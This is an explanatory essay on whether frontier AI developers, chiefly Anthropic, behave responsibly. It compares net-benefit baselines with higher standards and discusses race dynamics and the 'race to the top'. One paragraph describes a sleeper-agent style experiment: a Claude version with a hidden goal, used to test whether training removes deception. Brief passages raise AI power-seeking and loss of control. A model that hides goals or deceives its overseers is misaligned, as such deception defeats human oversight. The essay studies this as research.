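# Judging whether AI developers act responsibly, by net benefit and by higher standards

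## What it means to call an AI developer responsible

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The term usually refers to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, with Mistral in France and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek at or close behind the same level. Some of the people who build these systems think the systems could kill everyone, so people inside and outside the companies disagree about whether the companies behave responsibly. They often apply different tests without saying so.

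An exchange from 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, put two of the tests next to each other. Nanda, in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, disclosed that he had signed a non-disparagement agreement (a promise not to criticise the company) when he left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months there, and that the terms had obliged him to keep the agreement itself secret. Anthropic released him when he asked. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, told other former staff that they too could now talk about having signed. Nanda used his freedom to say mostly kind things. He was "broadly a fan" and thought the company was trying to do what was best for the world. His main criticism was that it seemed willing to push capabilities forward and worsen the race between developers without giving a clear public rationale. (He has a stake of his own here: Nanda went on to lead a research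 team at Google DeepMind, a competitor.)

A reader then asked whether Anthropic's policy work might make its net impact negative. Nanda replied that this was "totally plausible", but that the same was true of almost any significant actor in a complex situation. He said he would still bet on Anthropic, over any other lab, to push for policies he liked.

One commenter objected to framing the discussion around whether a company is net negative, because the company then only has to show that it isn't. The commenter preferred to ask what reasonable or high-value things the company could be doing, and pointed out that someone can think a company is net positive and still be disappointed in how it uses its power and resources. The commenter didn't know what the standard for a "responsible actor" should be, but set their own "quite a bit higher than '(barely) net positive in expectation'", where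 "in expectation" means averaged over possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

Nanda was guessing at the company's effects, while the commenter was proposing what standard a company should meet to be called "responsible", so you could accept both views.

### The senses of the word

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain who loses his ship to distinguish four senses of "responsibility". *Hart on Responsibility* lists them. The captain is responsible for his passengers because looking after them is his job (role). His drinking is responsible for the wreck (causal). A court may hold him responsible and punish him (liability). He is also responsible in that he is sane enough to answer for what he did (capacity). This last sense matters less for companies, because they aren't excused on grounds of insanity.

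Most people who argue about AI companies have another use of "responsible" in mind, the one we use when we say that a captain behaved irresponsibly or was never a responsible person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* treats this as a virtue, one that people also ascribe to institutions, and remarks that philosophers have given it very little attention. In practice it means acting with due care, which involves taking your duties seriously, finding out what might go wrong, and devoting resources to preventing it. The same article traces the word to eighteenth-century debates about representative government, where a responsible government was one that had to answer to the people. That older meaning still matters for AI because a company can be careful without answering to anyone outside it.

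Someone can cause harm and yet may not be to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion he had no reason to expect. A frontier developer would struggle to claim that it had no reason to expect the large risks, because its own staff describe them in public. It might still make that claim about some harm that nobody had thought of.

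The same encyclopedia says that minimally decent behaviour often seems insufficient for praise, which supports the commenter. "Responsible" is a compliment, and doing slightly more good than harm seems a weak reason to give it. But a company that fails to earn the compliment isn't necessarily irresponsible. That is an accusation and needs its own grounds, so a company may deserve neither word. Nanda made a related distinction about his own departure. Anthropic had paid for an independent lawyer to advise him on the agreement, which he called good and ethical "in a way that wasn't obligatory".

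"Responsible" differs in meaning from "safe", "trustworthy" and "least bad", though people often use those terms in its place. "Safe" describes a product or an outcome, "trustworthy" describes whether you can rely on what a company tells you, and "least bad" ranks a company against others. A developer could skip all testing for dangerous capabilities, say so openly, and release a model that turns out to be harmless. Its model would be safe and its statements trustworthy. If its rivals skipped the tests and lied about it, the developer might even be the least bad of them. It still wouldn't be responsible, because it took no care and the model was harmless only by luck.

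### The companies and the race between them

Anthropic attracts most of the argument because it claims most strongly to be responsible. All seven of its co-founders had worked at OpenAI before they started the company in 2021, Vox reported in 2023, and they said they wanted to build a "safety-first" company. They justified building powerful models by arguing that safety research needs them. Jared Kaplan, one of the seven, called that research "very, very bottlenecked by being able to do experiments on frontier models". Vox asked whether this approach makes AI safer than it would otherwise be or just makes it more powerful.

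Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose that its directors may weigh against profit. According to Vox, in practice this gives some legal protection if shareholders sue over a failure to maximise profits. It allows directors to put safety ahead of money but does little to compel them. To come closer to compelling them, Anthropic designed a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold a special class of shares that pay no dividends and can't be sold. Under the 2023 plan, these shares would eventually carry the right to elect and remove three of the company's five directors. In the terms of the last section, the legal form gives directors room to take care, and the trust is meant to make them answerable to someone.

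Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the model capabilities they treat as dangerous and what they will do when those capabilities appear. Under a typical framework, the company tests a new model for, say, the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. If the model crosses a set threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023 and rewrote it in February 2026. It uses the disputed word "responsible" in the framework's title, Responsible Scaling Policy.

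Competition gives every AI company a reason to cut back on testing and safeguards, even if its staff would all prefer a slower pace. This work takes time, and a rival that spends less time on it can release first and take the customers, the investment and the best researchers.

The clearest recent complaint about that pressure came from Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 after three years of research into training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). He thought OpenAI's staff had not taken the stakes to heart, while Anthropic's staff understood them well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly as they would.

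Although that sounds like an accusation of carelessness, Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. He was worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He was condemning Anthropic's decision to stay in a race that he expects to produce lapses, not reporting a particular lapse. His criticism will matter much more to someone who thinks due care includes staying out of situations where you'll be tempted to abandon it than to someone who judges companies only by their record so far.

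Two current Anthropic employees backed parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend), confirmed that staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He estimated the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade and added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Their statements are about the danger and the incentives, and in the remarks that Nolan quotes, neither man calls his employer irresponsible.

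Many people expect the race to get worse because of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, which in its full form happens without human involvement. If a more capable model speeds up work on the next one, a small lead can grow into a large one, and developers have less time to check each model. Nolan reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a post that racing towards recursive self-improvement was risky, and that he favoured both voluntary slowing and binding rules for every developer. In the same post he argued that making future AI safer will take more powerful AI, which would be a reason to keep building it despite the risk. Kaplan had said something similar about safety research three years earlier.

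### Who uses the label, and what they decide by it

People deciding where to work often use the word "responsible". Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, explained his move to Anthropic by saying that a job there might be his best way to help "the transition to advanced AI go well". He was drawn partly by the chance to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, and he said he wasn't confident that Anthropic was the best place for him. This reasoning compares his own options, so it could hold even if Anthropic fell well short of a demanding standard, provided that his work there did enough good.

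Some employees decide whether to stay at an AI developer by judging whether it is responsible. Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI hoping that it would "behave more responsibly as they got closer to achieving AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work). In *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, he says he left after he "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". He was judging whether OpenAI's leaders were fit to handle a technology that didn't exist yet, so he could decide they weren't without pointing to any harm they had done.

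Funders and investors decide whether to put money into a developer, and on what terms. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Vox that for investors who care only about returns "we just might not be the right company". Ordinary shareholders may soon face the same choice, since Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to list on the stock market. Both will have to disclose their risks in a prospectus. Customers have a narrower choice among a handful of suppliers.

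Lawmakers decide how much to leave to a company's own judgement. In 2024 a group of US senators asked OpenAI, among other safety questions, whether it would drop any contract terms that could penalise employees who raise concerns, for instance by excluding them from the occasions when staff of a private company can sell their shares. OpenAI answered that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Stein-Perlman complained in *Zach Stein-Perlman's Shortform* that this repeated an old assurance and didn't answer the question. Based on the text he quotes, he seems to be right, because employees can keep their shares and still be barred from selling them.

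One person can reasonably apply different standards to different decisions. Nanda had recommended that several friends take jobs in safety and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) at Anthropic, and felt good about it. He said he would be much more hesitant to recommend a team that worked purely on capabilities. His opinion of the company was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the work his friends would be contributing to.

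The type of decision also matters. Someone choosing among existing suppliers or employers only needs to rank them, and can pick the best even if all are poor. A lawmaker deciding whether to let a company inspect itself can refuse every company, and most of the people harmed by a mistake would have had no say. So a researcher could consistently take a job at the developer she thinks least bad and tell a senator that no developer, including her employer, should inspect itself. The mistake is to reuse a verdict reached for the first purpose for the second, so that "I'd work there" becomes "they can be trusted". A reader in the 2024 thread had a similar worry, that technical staff who found Anthropic's policy work disappointing might tell themselves that policy is complicated and defer to their colleagues, leaving the company with "pretty little accountability" from the people best placed to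 object.

### Three families of standard

Most of the tests that people apply fall into three families.

A developer passes the net-benefit test if the world is expected to be better with it than without it. The result can depend on the baseline, which is the course of events assumed to happen without the developer. Nanda's remark about net impact is an example of this approach.

Other standards limit the risk that a developer may impose on people who never agreed to it. They apply to the danger that the company itself creates, and good done elsewhere doesn't automatically justify exceeding the limit. In the same way, saving lives at work doesn't entitle a surgeon to drive home drunk.

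The remaining family of standards concerns whether a developer makes good use of its position, meaning its money, technical knowledge, access to governments, and leverage (the ability to change what other actors do). The commenter raised this by asking about high-value things a company could be doing. Both this family and the limits on risk count as a higher bar, a standard that a developer can fail even though it does more good than harm.

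Some invented numbers illustrate the differences. Suppose that without a certain developer the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 12 percent, all of it from rivals. The developer's example makes rivals more careful, which lowers the risk from them to 7 percent, but its own models add 4 percentage points, for a total of 11 percent. If we count only catastrophe, the developer passes the net-benefit test by one point. It also imposes a 4 percent chance of catastrophe on everybody else, which would break almost any limit we accept for other industries. If it could have lowered the total to 8 percent by using the same money and influence differently, it has also made poor use of its position.

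A developer can also fail the net-benefit test while keeping the risk it directly creates within a set limit. Its models might be nearly harmless, yet its commercial success might draw money into the field and push less careful rivals to hurry. Nanda's concern about race dynamics is an example. Inspecting the company's own products would not reveal this kind of harm.

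## The net-benefit test and its baselines

A developer passes the net-benefit test if this difference is above zero:

E[V | the developer acts as it does] − E[V | baseline] > 0

V stands for the value of the outcome, and E for its probability-weighted average. The probabilities should rest on what people could have known at the time, so a reckless company still fails if it gets lucky, and a careful one can still pass if it gets unlucky.

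In principle, V covers everything that matters, including deaths, jobs, cures for diseases and who ends up with power. Many people who worry about extinction count only catastrophe, because they think it outweighs the rest. This simplifies the net benefit to the risk of catastrophe under the baseline minus the risk with the developer.

Most of the difficulty in applying the net-benefit test comes from the baseline, which nobody can observe. People who argue about whether a company is "net positive" often have different baselines in mind.

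### Four baselines

Under the *never-founded* baseline, the company doesn't exist and everyone else acts as they would have without it. An item in *Poll For Topics of Discussion and Disagreement*, a LessWrong thread, describes this baseline in more detail than most serious discussions do. Voters were asked whether at least one of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind is net positive compared with a world where a time-travelling activist secretly paid its founders $10 billion each to drop the idea and leave the industry for 30 years.

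When people compare the world with a developer to the world without it, they usually don't specify what its founders would have done instead. This matters a lot for Anthropic because its founders came from OpenAI. If they had stayed, OpenAI might have become more careful, more capable, or both. Anthropic could pass the net-benefit test against a world where they stayed and fail it against one where they retired, or the reverse.

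Under the *replacement* baseline, a rival takes the company's place and gets its customers, its funding and most of its staff. Investors can reason this way too. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, put money into Anthropic and DeepMind because he thought AI was dangerous. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), he described his philosophy as wanting to "displace money that doesn't care". That works only if his money displaces someone else's instead of adding to the field's total funding. By the time of the interview, Tallinn thought the strategy had failed.

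Under the *best-conduct* baseline, the company exists but acts as well as it feasibly could while surviving as a frontier developer. This compares the company's conduct with its own other options. A company can at most match this baseline, so the result measures how far it falls short. Anyone who uses this baseline already accepts that the company has some duty to do better than the minimum.

Under the *nobody-built-it* baseline, no company or government builds systems of this kind. No single developer could bring that about by staying out. It would probably take an enforced agreement between countries.

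One person can reach different verdicts under different baselines without contradicting himself. Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in November 2025, gives an example in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025). When he imagines the AI landscape with and without Anthropic, he feels worse about the one without it. He also thinks that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to try to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) given what anyone now knows about doing it safely. Anthropic therefore passes if the baseline is a world where it was never founded, but fails if the baseline is close to a world where nobody builds the technology. He doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own, since that wouldn't produce the coordinated world.

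Much of the public argument goes wrong here. Anthropic may well have sped up AI, but critics who treat this as settling the matter overlook that the same speed-up might have happened without it, with less safety work. The speed-up alone therefore doesn't show that Anthropic fails against the never-founded baseline. Defenders answer that without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have held the frontier and sped up AI anyway, but this doesn't address the claim that the whole enterprise is a mistake.

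The right baseline depends on what you're deciding. Founders deciding whether to start a company need the never-founded baseline, and should estimate, rather than assume, how much other companies would fill their place. A board deciding how the company should behave needs the best-conduct baseline, since the company's existence isn't in question. A government considering a ban needs the nobody-built-it baseline, or a realistic approximation in which some developers break the ban.

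The date of the decision being judged also matters. A new competitor probably worsens the race most when it arrives, by showing investors and rivals that competition is possible. They will still know this if the company later closes. Founding a developer could therefore have been a mistake even if keeping it open is now better than closing it. "Is Anthropic net positive?" does not separate these two decisions.

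### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that if a certain company didn't exist, a rival would take its place and the risk of an AI catastrophe would be 20 percent. With the company, the risk is 19 percent. If the company acted as well as it could without sacrificing too much, the risk would be 14 percent. If nobody built AI as capable as the company's, the risk would be 1 percent, since less capable AI might still cause a catastrophe.

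| Baseline | Risk under the baseline | Risk with the company | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival took its place | 20% | 19% | Passes by 1 point |
| It acted as well as it could | 14% | 19% | Falls short by 5 points |
| Nobody built such systems | 1% | 19% | Fails by 18 points |

The company's conduct is the same in every row. It could truthfully say that it makes the world safer, even though it also helps to impose 18 points of avoidable risk on everyone.

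The never-founded baseline has no separate row because the example assumes that a rival would completely fill the gap, so the result is the same as under the replacement baseline. If a rival filled only part of the gap, there would be less competition, and the risk without the company might be, say, 18 percent. The company would then fail the net-benefit test by one percentage point.

Now suppose the estimate left out the effect of the company's presence on its rivals, which hurry because of it and add two points of risk. The total risk with the company is then 21 percent. Against the replacement baseline, the company now fails the test by one point instead of passing by one, even though its intentions and its own models haven't changed.

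Speeding up the race may not change how far a developer falls short of its best possible conduct. If the developer speeds up the race just by existing, it would do so even on its best behaviour, so the best it could achieve is 16 percent rather than 14, and it still falls short by five points. If it speeds up the race through something it could have avoided, such as releasing models earlier than it needed to, the best remains 14 percent and the shortfall grows to seven points.

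### What goes into a real estimate

A real estimate would have to add up at least seven things: the company's safety research that others use, the norms that rivals copy, its effect on policy, its acceleration of AI, the talent it attracts, the present harms of its products, and their benefits. Each must be compared with the baseline, which makes even the countable ones hard to measure.

The benefit of safety research is hard to measure, even though it seems the easiest to assess because anyone can read the papers. Safety research is a large part of Carlsmith's case for Anthropic, including the alignment research on frontier models that the company publishes and demonstrations of worrying behaviour in those models. But counting papers doesn't show how much they lower the risk, or whether academics would have found the same things a year later. Some of the research also makes models more useful,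 which helps to sell them.

Some also dispute whether safety research needs frontier models as urgently as developers claim. In *Vote on Anthropic topics to discuss*, a 2024 LessWrong thread, a commenter asked whether Anthropic should still scale as fast as it does if it were the only leading developer and nobody could catch up soon. The commenter guessed not, because researchers still had so much to learn from the models they already had. If that's right, much of the scaling is meant to keep up with competitors, and the net-benefit estimate shouldn't count it as a safety benefit.

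Anthropic hopes that rivals will copy its practices, a strategy it calls a race to the top. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety frameworks that are structurally similar to Anthropic's. In *Two Anthropics* (2026), a post on his personal blog, Dubach grants this but adds that some of the resemblance may be parallel development, since large labs under similar regulatory pressure write similar documents. To tell copying from parallel development, you'd want to know what the rivals were planning beforehand, which only they know. Even clear copying might not lower the risk much if the rivals copied the structure of Anthropic's framework but left out the parts that cost money.

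A developer's effect on policy could be good or bad. Lawmakers may find a developer unusually believable when it says its own product is dangerous. But a developer with a reputation for care may also reassure them that the industry can look after itself, and so help defeat a bill that would have done more good than all the developer's research. The effect is hard to measure because companies do much of their lobbying in private and any bill passes or fails for many reasons.

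Acceleration is probably the largest harm, and people disagree widely about it. In the 2024 thread, one commenter guessed that Claude 3, which Anthropic had just released, would bring OpenAI's next models forward by about three months, and suspected that the effect compounds because each release attracts investment that speeds up the next. Another commenter thought that Anthropic had done a lot of harm by driving the race, but that Claude 3 hadn't added much to it. OpenAI's later releases don't settle the disagreement, since nobody knows when they would have come out otherwise.

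Even knowing how much a developer changed release dates wouldn't be enough to judge its net benefit. In an earlier exchange, in the months after GPT-4 came out, a critic guessed that Anthropic's existence had shortened the time to transformative AI by three to five months, mainly by pushing OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. Someone replied that this confused when a product is released with when the technology is developed, since research would have continued while ChatGPT was unreleased. They added that lawmakers would have started paying attention later, which would have cancelled some of the benefit of the delay. Releasing products three months earlier could therefore mean three months less time to prepare, or more, or hardly any less.

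Even an AI company may not know how much AI is speeding up its own work. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a March 2026 poll of 130 of the company's research staff. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Anthropic's model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic also found an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

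How much such gains speed up AI progress as a whole is a separate question. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the pace of progress this way would take an uplift about ten times larger than the fourfold one it sees. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, disputes this. Its author thinks that overall progress would already double if staff worked about five times faster, and that 40 times faster would do much more than that. The two estimates of what it takes to double the pace therefore differ by a factor of about eight. The title makes it fairly clear that the author doesn't believe the fourfold figure either. These estimates all concern work inside one company, and the net-benefit test also requires a guess at how much of that progress rivals would have made without it.

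Hiring can both add to and subtract from a developer's net benefit. Careful people may make the developer more careful, but hiring them takes them away from non-profits, governments and other companies. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic may already employ too much of the AI safety community, and he lists groupthink and a reluctance to criticise Anthropic among the possible harms. He also warns that anyone who imagines the world without Anthropic has to imagine what its thousands of employees would be doing instead.

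AI's present harms and benefits include scams, lost jobs, faster medical research and much everyday convenience. Most of these shrink when a single company is measured against the replacement baseline. If Claude vanished, most of its customers would use a rival's model, so only the difference in quality and price between the two counts as a benefit. The totals for the whole industry are unknown. Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) describes an interactive tool, built by Anthropic, that lets people try out their own assumptions about the US economy. At one extreme, growth rises modestly and workers barely notice. At the other, GDP rises sharply, nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI, and fewer than half of them find new ones.

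### The estimates people have made

Nobody appears to have published an estimate that quantifies all these components and gives an error range for the total. There are only a few judgements from people who have thought about the question a lot.

Carlsmith's assessment is among the more careful. He thinks Anthropic is net positive in expectation, because frontier developers can do some valuable things that others can't, and Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He judges that this outweighs its marginal contribution to the race and to dangerous deployment. But he is less sure of this than he would like to be, and he is wary of arguments that rely on Anthropic doing the valuable things when they would seriously hurt its business. This concern greatly reduces the benefit to be expected, since the actions that matter most, such as stopping at a dangerous moment, are likely to be the ones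 that would hurt its business. He doesn't quantify any of this, and he was about to start work at Anthropic when he wrote it.

Other estimates have been negative. When a forum user asked for numerical ratings of AI companies' influence per dollar spent, one commenter's median guess for Anthropic was −75, with an average AI company at −100. The commenter also saw a significant chance, though below 50 percent, that Anthropic was the worst of the companies, because its focus on safety might create a false sense of security and prevent good regulation. Another critic said their uncertainty spanned orders of magnitude, but all the numbers were negative.

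I wouldn't put weight on the −75 as a measurement, and its author probably wouldn't either.

 It does show that someone can rank a company above its rivals and still think the world would be better without it.

### The case for the test

Checking whether a developer ran the tests it promised is easier than estimating its net benefit, which involves a lot of guesswork. But keeping such promises matters mostly because of the effect on what happens. A developer could follow every procedure and still make a catastrophe more likely, so judging companies only by what people can check would leave out what most people are worried about.

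The test also applies to everyone, including OpenAI, Meta and government laboratories. For a developer that lets anyone download its models, as DeepSeek does, the comparison with a world where it was never founded depends on whether someone else would have released an equally capable model. Critics have to pass the test as well. A campaign that slows down the most careful developer and leaves the others alone could make things worse, however good its motives.

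Another advantage is that people don't fail the test just for entering a bad situation in order to improve it. A doctor who takes a job in a prison that harms its prisoners becomes part of that institution, but the prisoners may be much better off because she did. Condemning everyone who works at such places would drive out the people most likely to object from the inside. Carlsmith knows safety researchers at institutions that he thinks are much more likely than Anthropic to be net negative, and he still thinks they are right to work there. His rough rule is that a new employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so working for a harmful one is harmful by default, but the good done in a particular job can outweigh that harm.

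### Objections and replies

Some people think it is impossible to know whether a developer's effect is good or bad. The invented example shows that this is a serious concern. If the estimate that the company lowers the risk by one point has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of four points, which is small given the disagreements above, there is about a 40 percent chance that the company raises the risk.

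Defenders can reply that expected value was made for decisions under uncertainty, and that a 60 percent chance of doing good is better than a 40 percent chance. Nanda's remark that almost any significant actor might be net negative supports this reply, since refusing to judge until we are certain whether an actor's net effect is good or bad would mean never judging anyone. The reply is fair for someone who has to choose, but it's a weak basis for telling the public that a company is good for the world.

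The other verdicts are more certain, so it can be easier to know that a company should have acted differently than to know whether it should exist. With the same error, the five-point shortfall from best conduct has about an 89 percent chance of being real, and the 18-point shortfall from the nobody-built-it baseline is close to certain. The errors on those comparisons may be larger, but so are the gaps.

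A related worry is that the people with the best information have reasons to estimate in their own favour. The commenter who asked about scaling without competitors argued that stakes this high distort people's thinking about whether to pursue them, and mentioned prestige and power as well as money. In the comments under Carlsmith's post, one reader asked why he was comfortable taking equity (shares in the company) when his job might require him to say that a model was unsafe. An Anthropic employee who holds equity answered that their shares hardly ever crossed their mind when they argued internally for commercially costly things. Someone else pointed out that not noticing a bias is poor evidence of not having one. The employee conceded that outsiders had no reason to take their word for it, and thought that their social environment and stable, high-status job probably biased them more than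 the shares did.

Carlsmith decided to accept the equity for now, partly because of what he could donate and partly for his own security and his family. He acknowledges the conflict of interest and notes that it is worst for the company's leaders, who have the most equity and the most influence. There is also a selection effect. People who think a company is harmful mostly don't join it, so its staff would tend to believe in it even if equity influenced nobody's judgement.

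Outsiders aren't neutral either. Some work for competitors, and some have friends who would think less of them for defending an AI company. Bias is therefore a reason to discount a company's own estimate and to get others from people with different interests, but the question still needs an answer. It is hard to say how much to discount. When the claimed margin is one point, even a mild bias could account for all of it.

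Another objection is that the formula adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. In the extreme scenario from Anthropic's economic tool, more than 7 percent of all workers lose their jobs and don't find new ones, while GDP rises sharply. The total could easily be positive, but that wouldn't help those workers. A defender can adjust V so that losses to people who are badly off count for more, as economists routinely do. This accounts for inequality but not for whether the people harmed consented, and some harms may be of a kind that benefits to other people can't offset.

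The remaining objection is that a net benefit barely above zero deserves little praise. Defenders of the test can agree, because it was only meant to establish whether a developer is acceptable. They can also point out that a small reduction in risk can be a large benefit when the risk is human extinction. With about eight billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a company that really removed it would have done more good than almost any organisation in history. By the same arithmetic, the five percentage points by which the invented company fell short of its best conduct amount to 400 million expected deaths.

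## The argument that someone less careful would build it anyway

People who defend safety-minded AI developers usually compare the world with the company to one where a rival takes its place. Their argument has four premises:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI soon, whatever this company does.
2. The company is more careful than whoever would take its place.
3. It has to work at the frontier for its safety research and its influence to be worth much.
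4. Its presence doesn't speed up the race enough to cancel the good it does.

If all four are true, the company passes the net-benefit test against the replacement baseline. Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gave a short version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that not building AI would deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless, so Anthropic had looked for a middle way.

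### Whether somebody else would build it

Several companies now have the staff, chips and money to train frontier models, so one company leaving wouldn't stop the technology. Governments have shown little interest in stopping it either. When Amodei proposed in September 2026 that the industry slow down, President Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still thought a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first.

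Some critics deny that any of this is inevitable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that regulation changes which uses of a technology make money, and that companies pursue the profitable ones. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic, quoted in The Week's *Anthropic*, accuses the industry of holding everyone hostage to a future that people are still free to reject. They are right that governments could stop or redirect AI, but a company can't infer from that what its rivals would do if it left tomorrow. Still, a company with access to lawmakers can't treat their decisions as outside its influence.

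China is the hardest case for the critics. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities China would lead on, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination. Even if China will build advanced AI regardless, coming second might not be a disaster.

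The weakest part of the premise is that someone else would build it soon. If the leading company stopped, the others would need at least as long as its lead to reach its present level, and perhaps longer, because they would have nobody to copy. So the premise is more accurate for a company in the middle of the pack than for the leader. Karpf thinks Anthropic is now winning the race. If he's right, Anthropic has more control over the pace than it did when it was founded, and can't as easily use its competitors' speed to excuse its own.

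### Whether the company is more careful

Anthropic can point to some evidence that it is more careful. It had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a limited set of partners could use them, for defensive work. Amodei wrote that the delay probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. He was replying to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had listed cases where he thought the company fell short. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reprinted the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He agreed that the choices Amodei listed had put Anthropic at a disadvantage, but thought other considerations had forced the company to make several of them.

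People often imagine a worse replacement for Anthropic than the likely one. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically" (Olson, *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*). But the rivals best placed to replace Anthropic are probably OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which may not be the least cautious.

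Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly matched Anthropic's pledge to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like that of employees. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support for Amodei's proposal, Alberto reports. OpenAI's chief scientist had already supported slowing down. Praising a slowdown is easy, and none of this proves that OpenAI would be as careful as Anthropic, but it does make it harder to assume that OpenAI would race regardless of what others did.

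Being more careful than a rival may also not be enough. Olson asks why everyone would be safer if an "intelligence explosion", a rapid run of AI systems building better ones, happened first at Anthropic. The answer depends on how much a careful developer could reduce the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, and that a careless company would lose control of it 65 percent of the time and a careful one 60 percent. It would then be slightly better for the careful company to build it first, but far better for nobody to build it until somebody had solved the control problem. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence suggests that this is a real possibility.

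### The race to the top

Some safety research does need a company's own models. In 2023 a Vox reporter sat in on a meeting where Hubinger described a version of Claude with one goal that users could see and another that they couldn't, which was to say "paperclip" as often as possible. His team wanted to know whether standard training methods would remove the deception. Kaplan warned him not to assume they would fail, since simple deception might disappear just because it's inefficient. Researchers who could only chat with a finished model couldn't have run this experiment. But it didn't require the best model in the world, and a company some way behind could probably have run it too.

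Amodei relies more on influence. In *Part 2* he says the "race to the top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and then using something like market forces to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. They have to match its practices if they want to hire the same people. The public can oversee the whole industry better if Anthropic publishes detailed analyses of the risks.

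Amodei's main example is recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and he says many joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He says the other companies almost always become much more interested in X after a few candidates tell them this. He thinks people underestimate such effects because they are decentralised and mostly out of sight.

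This mechanism is plausible and the use of it is clever, but the account is Amodei's own, and he doesn't say which practices spread this way or which companies copied them. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will cite X whether or not it determined their choice, and so mislead other companies about what matters to recruits. The mechanism should work best for practices that recruits can see and rivals can copy without giving up much. A rival might publish a safety framework to win recruits, but accept losing some rather than hold back its best model for four months.

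Two researchers discussed a similar question in a forum debate about whether one project or several should build advanced AI. One thought a single responsible company could change the whole situation by sharing a solution to alignment, by producing strong evidence that ordinary training leads AI systems to seek power, or by showing that good safety practices are commercially viable. He also thought such evidence was more likely to appear if several companies were working at the frontier. The other guessed that a shared alignment solution would have a 75 percent chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for the evidence of power-seeking and 20 percent for showing that good safety practices are commercially viable. He doubted that a company would give its rivals anything as valuable as an alignment solution. He had seen pressure on companies to publish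 some safety framework, but not to publish a good one.

Embedded evaluators are probably the best recent example in Amodei's favour. Anthropic committed to them on its own, OpenAI soon followed, and a voluntary accord between the White House and the leading companies then recommended similar steps. Mowshowitz thinks the companies are doing good things here but haven't delivered all the access they promised, because full access is expensive and exposes their trade secrets.

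None of this requires Anthropic to be first. Amodei says the leader can do more to raise other companies' standards, but he adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. Calvin's complaints included an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei agreed that this was one of several things the company could have handled better, but insisted that the strategy is "hugely more effective" at the frontier. A close second would still be at the frontier, and it could win recruits from its rivals, publish research they would want to use, and get meetings with senators. So Amodei's reasons support staying near the front much better than they support pulling ahead.

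### Whether it speeds up the race

Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field" and calls this a real tension in his strategy. He thinks Anthropic's record shows that the gains have been worth the acceleration.

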